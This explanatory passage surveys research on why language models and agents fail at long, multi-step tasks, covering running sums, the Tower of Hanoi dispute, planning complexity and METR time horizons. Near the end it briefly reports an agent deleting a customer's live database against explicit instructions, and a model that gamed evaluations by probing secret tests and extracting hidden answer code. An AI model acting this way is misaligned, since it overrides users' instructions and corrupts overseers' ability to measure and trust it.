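Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 14 and "chair" for −30, receiving "apple" and then "chair" takes the total from 0 to 14 and then to −16.

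The first test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, working without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant step accuracy of only 95.5%. The models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so combining the two seems to be part of the difficulty.

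Larger models lasted for many more turns, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. Combining several outputs from one model did not help as much as using a larger model.

#### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one early mistake carried forward would not by itself explain the drop.

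The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length contributed to their decline. But at the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

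Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text consistently with what came before. This lets them follow worked examples in a prompt, but it may also lead them to follow a history full of wrong totals with more wrong totals.

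Self-conditioning starts only after a model's first mistake, so it can't explain that mistake or affect the step horizon, which ends there. It matters in tasks where the model could still recover. Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic tests of agents that shop online or act in simulated households.

Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons through each turn from scratch. Its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too. Telling them to check their answers helped only partly, and asking them to reason in writing did not eliminate the effect.

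#### Thousands of steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Reasoning models handled far longer lists.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
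| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The error rates in the last column are calculated from the formula, so they depend on its assumptions. They correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This difference would be hard to detect in a short test, yet GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

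Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so limited depth does not explain why these models fail. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task is parallelisable. Their results therefore show how reliably models use the methods they have learned, and those methods could change with training.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sinha and colleagues wanted to settle an argument that began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves,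 so three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023.

On easy puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary models. They did clearly better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have fundamental limits in exact computation and do not reason consistently across puzzles.

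#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author and later said the paper had begun as a joke. It argued that the models had run out of output tokens, and that some outputs included a note that the list of moves was cut short. This objection is fair for the largest puzzles, since a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, more than Claude's limit of 64,000. But a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already fallen to zero at that size.

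The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's partner unless their own partner is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. This objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

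In a small test, Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, rather than to list the moves themselves, and the programs they wrote were correct. This shows that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan similarly argued that the original tests had measured what models can do without tools.

#### Reasoning or execution

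Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. In the ten-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right and does not correct mistakes would solve the puzzle with the following probabilities.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
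| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A constant error rate per move can explain the sudden collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The way the model works doesn't have to change as the puzzle grows. If the models already knew the procedure, it is also unsurprising that supplying it didn't help.

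The Tower of Hanoi is not inherently serial either, since a player can work out any move without working out the earlier ones. Which disk moves depends on how many times the move's number can be divided evenly by 2. For example, 12 can be divided twice, so the third-smallest disk moves on move 12. A similar rule gives the pegs.

Accumulated slips explain River Crossing less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about five moves in a solvable version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A model that can make 100 correct moves in one puzzle but only five in another probably lacks a good plan for the second, perhaps because solutions to River Crossing are rarer in its training data. Accumulated slips also don't directly explain why models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

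### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the problem lies in the architecture and that training can't remove it. They say current models lose track of an exact state after 19 to 31 steps and should hand longer tasks to software.

In Guo and colleagues' main test, the model receives a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order, and must find a shortest series of swaps between neighbours that produces the target. The researchers compared written reasoning alone with a set-up in which the model could call an exact solver. The horizon in the table is the solution length at which accuracy without the solver drops to 50%.

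| Model | Written reasoning alone | With the solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 94.2% | 31 |

On problems adapted from real software repairs, the same four models scored 24% to 37% alone and 86% to 93% with the solver. Across both tests, they scored 24% to 42% alone and 86% to 94% with the solver. Guo and colleagues give wider ranges in their conference slides, 17% to 42% and 76% to 94%.

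The gap is large partly because the solver does nearly all the computation. Once the model has described a swap puzzle correctly, it only has to copy the solver's answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that less perfect tools would help less.

#### What the theory establishes

Instead of a constant error rate, Guo and colleagues assume one that rises with the number of steps d,

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

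where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is how fast attention decays and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier states. The chance of getting m steps right is then at most

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

The calculation for GPT-4o uses ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, so the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The formula then gives a 50% chance of completing 22 steps without an error. With a constant error rate of 2%, the 50% horizon would be 34 steps.

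The curve fits GPT-4o's scores well, including 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. But the fit shows only that errors become more frequent, which could have many causes. γ and L affect the curve only through their ratio, so accuracy scores can't show that the model has a working memory of 150 steps.

To explain the rising errors, Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how many different states a transformer can track. Using unofficial estimates of GPT-4o's size, they calculate that its limit is about 2¹¹²⁷⁵. Following 16 items through 50 steps requires the model to distinguish about 2²²¹² histories, which they describe as "still within bounds". The model therefore fails at a task that is within the theorem's limit. According to the slides, total capacity is not the binding constraint.

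Guo and colleagues instead blame a bottleneck within each step. They assume that an attention head can make good use of only about √n positions in a text of n tokens. Taken literally, that is about 358 positions for a context of 128,000 tokens. To make the next swap, a model needs only the latest arrangement of the 16 items. That arrangement contains about 44 bits of information, and the model can write it down in a few dozen tokens, so 358 positions seem to be enough.

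The researchers also assume that the horizon grows with model size, in proportion to the square root of the number of attention heads times the size of each head. The predictions are within about half a step of the horizons measured for four open models, which range from 19 to 28 steps. However, the researchers chose the formula's constant to fit the data, and the two largest models have the same predicted horizon. Bigger models also differ from smaller ones in much more than their attention heads.

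#### Whether training can raise the limit

The claim of an architectural ceiling depends heavily on one fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions with every intermediate state written out. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points according to the paper, but by 0.9 according to the slides. The paper's main results also list fine-tuned scores for GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Opus, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although it describes fine-tuning only for the Llama model. As the researchers partly concede, an experiment with one small model and 5,000 examples cannot show that all training would fail.

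There is also direct evidence against a general ceiling. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running product of a sequence of rearrangements, which requires exact state tracking. The models made no errors on sequences of up to 128 elements, four times the highest claimed horizon.

Guo and colleagues also argue that the cause is architectural because different companies' models tend to fail on the same problems. The correlations between models range from 0.81 to 0.91, and still average about 0.73 after controlling for solution length. But some puzzles may be harder than others with solutions of the same length, and the models probably learned from much of the same text.

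#### Why 2,100 steps are possible elsewhere

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Its horizon was 29 steps on the swap puzzles, but it could add up more than 100 numbers in a single turn, even with a stricter required success rate of 80%. The difference must therefore come largely from the tasks.

In the running sum, the model is given the plan and has to keep track of one number, while in the swap puzzle it has to find the plan and keep track of the order of up to 16 items. An easy method is to repeatedly swap any neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, which always gives a shortest solution. A model that doesn't find this method may compare many possible routes, so a solution with 29 moves can take hundreds of steps of reasoning, although the horizon counts only the moves in the solution.

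Also, GPT-5 set the record of 2,176 steps, and Guo and colleagues did not test that model. Their range of 19 to 31 is best read as applying only to the models and tasks they tested. Their practical advice is still sound, because a program that can do exact work with little compute is usually more reliable than a model that does it in writing.

### Counting identical letters

Counting is an even simpler procedure than a running sum. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, a Stanford study by Dai and Fan from May 2026, tested 126 model variants by asking them to count the letters in rows such as "a, a, a, a" without tools. The rows started at about 32 letters and got longer for as long as a model passed. At each stage, the model counted 16 rows of slightly different lengths, and it passed if its average error was below 5% of the typical length.

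The scores, which Dai and Fan, in *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, list in full, include these.

| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2,176 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1,536 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 768 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 544 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 |
| GPT-5 | 112 |

The pass mark allows an average error of about 109 at a length of 2,176, so a model with that capacity need not count exactly up to that number. The individual runs that Dai and Fan show are more impressive, with correct counts up to a certain length and then wild guesses, often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000.

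GPT-5 did much worse than Claude 4 Sonnet here, but much better on the running sum. (GPT-5's longest list also had 2,176 words, by coincidence.) The instructions help explain the difference. Dai and Fan told the models to return only a whole number, whereas Sinha and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length. Some models counted step by step anyway (Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 143 trials and Claude 4.6 Opus in 73), so the scores mix direct answers with written counting.

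Models with built-in reasoning used several times as many tokens as their ordinary versions but performed only slightly better. Written reasoning may be unusually ineffective for identical letters, because a model copying a list of different words can find its place from the last word it wrote, but to copy a row of 800 identical letters it must already have a way to determine when to stop.

Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited supply of internal states, much as people count on their fingers. In Gemma 3 27B, they could read the count from the activations until the model started to fail at 27 letters. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models of about 30 billion parameters and could still read the count when the answer was wrong. However, the representations of neighbouring large numbers were three to six times closer together than those of neighbouring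 small ones. On this account, the model keeps the count but then fails to distinguish 80 from 81. The same difficulty, which is unrelated to the number of layers, makes parity hard to learn.

### Long problems without a supplied plan

The problems in *LongCoT*, a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues released in 2026, also require planning. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps and can require tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do each step on its own, but at the benchmark's release GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores show only what leading models could do in early 2026.

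A model can score this low even if it rarely gets a step wrong. If a problem had 100 steps and any error made the final answer wrong, a model with a step accuracy of 97.7% would solve it 9.8% of the time. The benchmark's designers conclude that the models fail because they are weak at long reasoning, since they can do each step. But a model that can do a step may still get it wrong once in 40 attempts, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the failures come from poor planning or ordinary slips.

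In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab use the LongCoT benchmark to argue that people underestimate language models because they use them badly. Recursive language models (RLMs) can split up a problem and call themselves, or other models, on the parts. If the same model does much better this way, its low score without splitting reflects both its ability and the requirement to reason in one unbroken chain of thought.

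### A million steps with voting

The most extreme demonstration of splitting up a task again used the Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions. The prompt left out the rest of the puzzle's history, so neither its length nor the errors in it could mislead the model. The software also threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

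For every move, the software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. To see why this works so well, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a series in which the wrong answer wins, and it is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

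1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.8%, the required lead makes an enormous difference over the whole puzzle.

| Required lead | Chance of an error in one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Each extra vote in the lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 500, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

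Voting is much less effective at the end of a long calculation, when most runs may already contain an error. A vote after every move removes errors before they can affect later moves. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal improvements from majority votes on their single-turn sums.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Its procedure is known, the full state fits into a short prompt, and correct answers are always identical. But an ordinary program can also solve it in moments, so the method would be worth using only for steps that people can't easily program. Many such steps, like choosing how to restructure software, have several good answers, which makes votes hard to count. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the model misunderstands a particular position in the same way on most attempts, the mistake will win the vote.

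## Agents that plan and act over long tasks

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, that keeps choosing actions until it treats the task as finished. It has to organise its own work, whereas in the million-step Tower of Hanoi, ordinary software kept track of the disks and prompted the model with the same question at every move.

### Where an agent keeps its state

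Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that miscalculates sales tax. The agent reads the request, reasons in text about what to try, and writes a command to run the program's tests. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the context, which is the text the model can read. One test fails, so the agent opens the relevant file, changes a line and runs the tests again. This loop of reasoning, acting and reading the results can repeat hundreds of times.

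A coding agent's context holds the request, the agent's written reasoning and the output of its tools. The current version of the program is in files, and the agent can run tests to see which parts work. When the context fills up, the software running the agent usually summarises or deletes the oldest text. The agent can reread a file at any time, but it may lose the explanation of why an earlier fix failed if that was recorded only in its reasoning.

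This loop escapes the fixed-depth bound as a chain of thought does, because each round can build on the last and a longer task can have more rounds. Tools also do serial work. A ten-line program can run a billion dependent steps before the model has to produce another token.

But the bound still applies to each judgement that the agent doesn't write out. If it deletes a file without reasoning about it first, it has only a few forward passes to work out whether anything else needs that file. The answer may depend on a chain of references between files, and models are much worse at following such chains without writing out the steps. An agent that searches for the references and lists them avoids the problem.

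### How hard planning is

Theorists often study planning as a Markov decision process. The planner is always in one of a finite number of states and picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. Let Vₖ(s) be the best expected total reward from state s with k actions left. Then

Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each round of this calculation needs the values from the round before, so the serial dependency is as long as the plan.

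Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that optimal planning of this kind is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. To see why, we can turn a circuit of AND and OR gates into a planning problem where each gate is a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of its two inputs to visit next, while at an AND gate a coin toss determines this. The walk ends at one of the circuit's input bits and gives a reward only if that bit is 1.

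The planner can be certain of the reward exactly when the circuit outputs 1, because one good branch is enough at an OR gate, while an AND gate requires both. Evaluating such circuits is P-complete, so if TC0 ≠ P, no single forward pass can find optimal plans for problems of every size.

Chance makes this planning hard to do in parallel. If the outcome of every action is certain, a planner can find the best two-step routes between all pairs of states, join them into four-step routes, and so on, as in the signpost example. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the depth then needs to grow only as a power of log n.

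These results assume that the input lists every state. Most practical problems describe the states more compactly. For example, a description of 30 on-off switches covers about a billion states. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that for compact descriptions, even deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve such problems in the worst case. That includes a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length, but the limit isn't specific to transformers.

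### Results on classical planning tests

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the planner moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target configuration. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding a valid plan is easy. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks, which takes at most two moves per block.

In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when misleading words replaced the names of the actions and relations. Renaming does not change the number of moves or the depth of the computation, so the unfamiliar wording must have lowered the score. The model solved 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. It could write out its reasoning, and an easy method exists for solving these problems, so a poor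 choice of method or accumulated mistakes are more likely to have caused the failures than the number of layers.

A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave newer models problems from the International Planning Competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Renaming still made all the models worse, but by less than in earlier tests. So the failures of 2024 did not mark a fixed limit on planning by transformers.

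### The argument of *Hallucination Stations*

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models, and agents built on them, can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity. One pass through a transformer uses on the order of N²·d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the model's vectors. According to the time hierarchy theorem, computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Varin and Vishal Sikka conclude that a model must fail at any task in the prompt that takes more operations than the pass, and that an agent can't check another agent's work if checking takes too many operations.

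The argument holds for an answer that comes from a single pass, but an agent's answer usually comes from thousands of passes. A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰ operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each step is still one ordinary pass. But the limit on each pass doesn't matter if the model can divide the work into steps that are easy enough for one pass.

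Their other reason is that models can't write enough tokens, which is a fair point. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the school method takes a million multiplications, which would fill millions of tokens. But this limit comes from cost and length, and tools largely remove it, because the agent can write a one-line program and let the computer do the multiplications.

Matrix multiplication is also a poor example of a task that is too complex for one pass. The two n × n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, more than the n³ multiplications. Multiplying matrices of whole numbers is in TC0, because each entry is a sum of products that a circuit can compute in parallel. The number of operations that must be done in sequence matters more here than the total number.

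Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. To test whether AB = C for n × n matrices, we can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. Sikka and Sikka have a stronger case when the claim to be checked is that a delivery route is the shortest possible, because nobody knows a fast general way to check that. This difficulty affects people and ordinary software as much as language models.

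### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For most tasks, skilled contractors first do the work while METR times them. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve to the results of each model,

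ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,

where t is the human working time and p is the agent's probability of success. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on this suite, and most of the new figures were within the old confidence intervals.

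METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such tasks have serial dependencies, but how long a task takes people doesn't measure its number of dependent steps, because it can also take long if it requires rare knowledge or a lot of reading.

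In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite has few tasks long enough to test it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

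METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

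Earlier that month, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where software or a clear rule can check the result. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and noted that reinforcement learning works most naturally where results are easy to check.

Fast feedback helps an agent during training, by showing which attempts succeeded, and during the task, by showing what to repair. A coding agent sees a failing test within seconds, but the designer of an evaluation may not learn for months whether it measures anything useful. Slow feedback could therefore explain agents' weak results on tasks like evaluation design, even if those tasks don't involve long chains of dependent steps.

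### How firm the horizons are

Two re-analyses from late 2026 support METR's overall trend but cast doubt on individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the times humans took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact although they often come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

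*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes people. The study estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside this range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

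A curve that allows for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore show growth in general software ability more accurately than growth in the length of tasks models can complete.

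It is unclear how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the recent doubling time at about four months, but finds that four different curves fit the data equally well and give very different forecasts.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

An agent that fails half the time is often of little use without supervision, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed estimating them with a constant-hazard model, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This gives the step-horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so T is like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The horizon at success rate q is T · log₂(1/q).

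For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives these results.

| Success rate q | log₂(1/q) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 12.9 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |

Measured 80% horizons are much shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts. In February 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, while the model predicts 4.7 hours at 80%. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 37 seconds instead of the predicted 77. METR (2026) later fixed a mistake in its method, and the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is far too little to close the gap for Opus 4.6.

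The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 44 minutes, because it often fails the difficult tasks even when they are short. A single half-life of 4.9 hours would give an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes.

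Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people.

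These results suggest that an agent's failures depend more on the particular task than on chance during the attempt. The hazard could still be constant within each task, with a half-life that differs from task to task.

The 80% horizons are also less certain than they look. METR (2026) points out that the same two parameters, α and β, determine both horizons, so the 80% figure is not measured separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can even fall.

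The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. With the February figures for Opus 4.6, METR's curve would give a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds, while a constant hazard would give 13 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Horizons may be shorter still in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

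However, the 26.7-hour figure comes from scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements. Some of the requests inside the companies may also have been impossible to fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. It is still plausible that agents do worse on those requests than on METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

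### Which failures come from serial dependency

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Failures in Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) fit this diagnosis. Agents ran a simulated vending machine business, which required simple decisions over a long period. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops from which it rarely recovered.

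An agent that forgets an order has lost track of a state, and its later decisions build on the mistake. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the moment when the context filled up, so running out of memory was not the main cause. The shopping and household agents that Sinha and colleagues studied also belong in this group, since they made more mistakes after earlier ones. In all these cases, the agents failed to keep a correct record or to recover from an error. The number of layers was not the obstacle, because the agents could write as they worked.

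Other failures result from a single bad decision. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had clearly told it to make no changes. The agent had more access than it needed. The task did not require a long chain of reasoning, though one might have prevented the deletion.

Agents can also pursue the wrong goal skilfully. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was hard to interpret because it depended so heavily on how METR treated these runs. Finding and using such an exploit takes several dependent steps, so this behaviour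 is closer to success than failure at long tasks.

The tasks that GPT-5 failed on all six attempts are harder to classify. The model may lack a piece of knowledge, misunderstand the instructions in the same way each time, or make an error so often that it occurs in all six attempts. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from scores alone, but they could give the agent correct partial solutions that stop at different points and see which ones it can finish. If it still fails with only one step left, the length of the task isn't the cause.

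### What helps

Keeping state outside the model helps most when something other than the model updates it. An agent may write in its notes that all the tests pass when they don't, and a later summary will repeat the mistake. Rerunning the tests corrects it. Short prompts with an accurate state also protect against the effect of earlier errors, as the million-step Tower of Hanoi result showed. But someone has to know what the state should contain, and a coding agent can't tell in advance which detail of a large program it will need.

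Guo and colleagues' tests with a solver provide strong evidence for using exact tools when a task has a precise description. But a solver can't correct a wrong description of the problem, and no existing program can decide whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

Independent checks can also make a large difference. In 2023, Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 on its own, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 criticised its plans, and 88 when the criticism came from a program that checks plans exactly. The second copy had accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans. Newer models are much better at checking, but an independent check is still preferable because a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again when it reviews the answer. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a check is of little use if the agent can read or change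 it.

An agent with a reliable check can restart after a failure, and the amount of work it needs depends heavily on where it restarts. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 10 hours completes a 40-hour task without failure in one of every 16 attempts on average. If the check comes only at the end, the agent needs an average of 640 hours of work to succeed. If the task is split into eight 5-hour parts with a check after each, each part succeeds 71% of the time, and the average falls to about 57 hours.

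Real agents gain less from restarts than they would if attempts were independent, because their failures tend to repeat. If six attempts at a task near GPT-5's horizon each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But GPT-5 failed all six attempts on about a third of those tasks. On these, a different model or method is more likely to help than another identical attempt.

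### Dividing the work among agents

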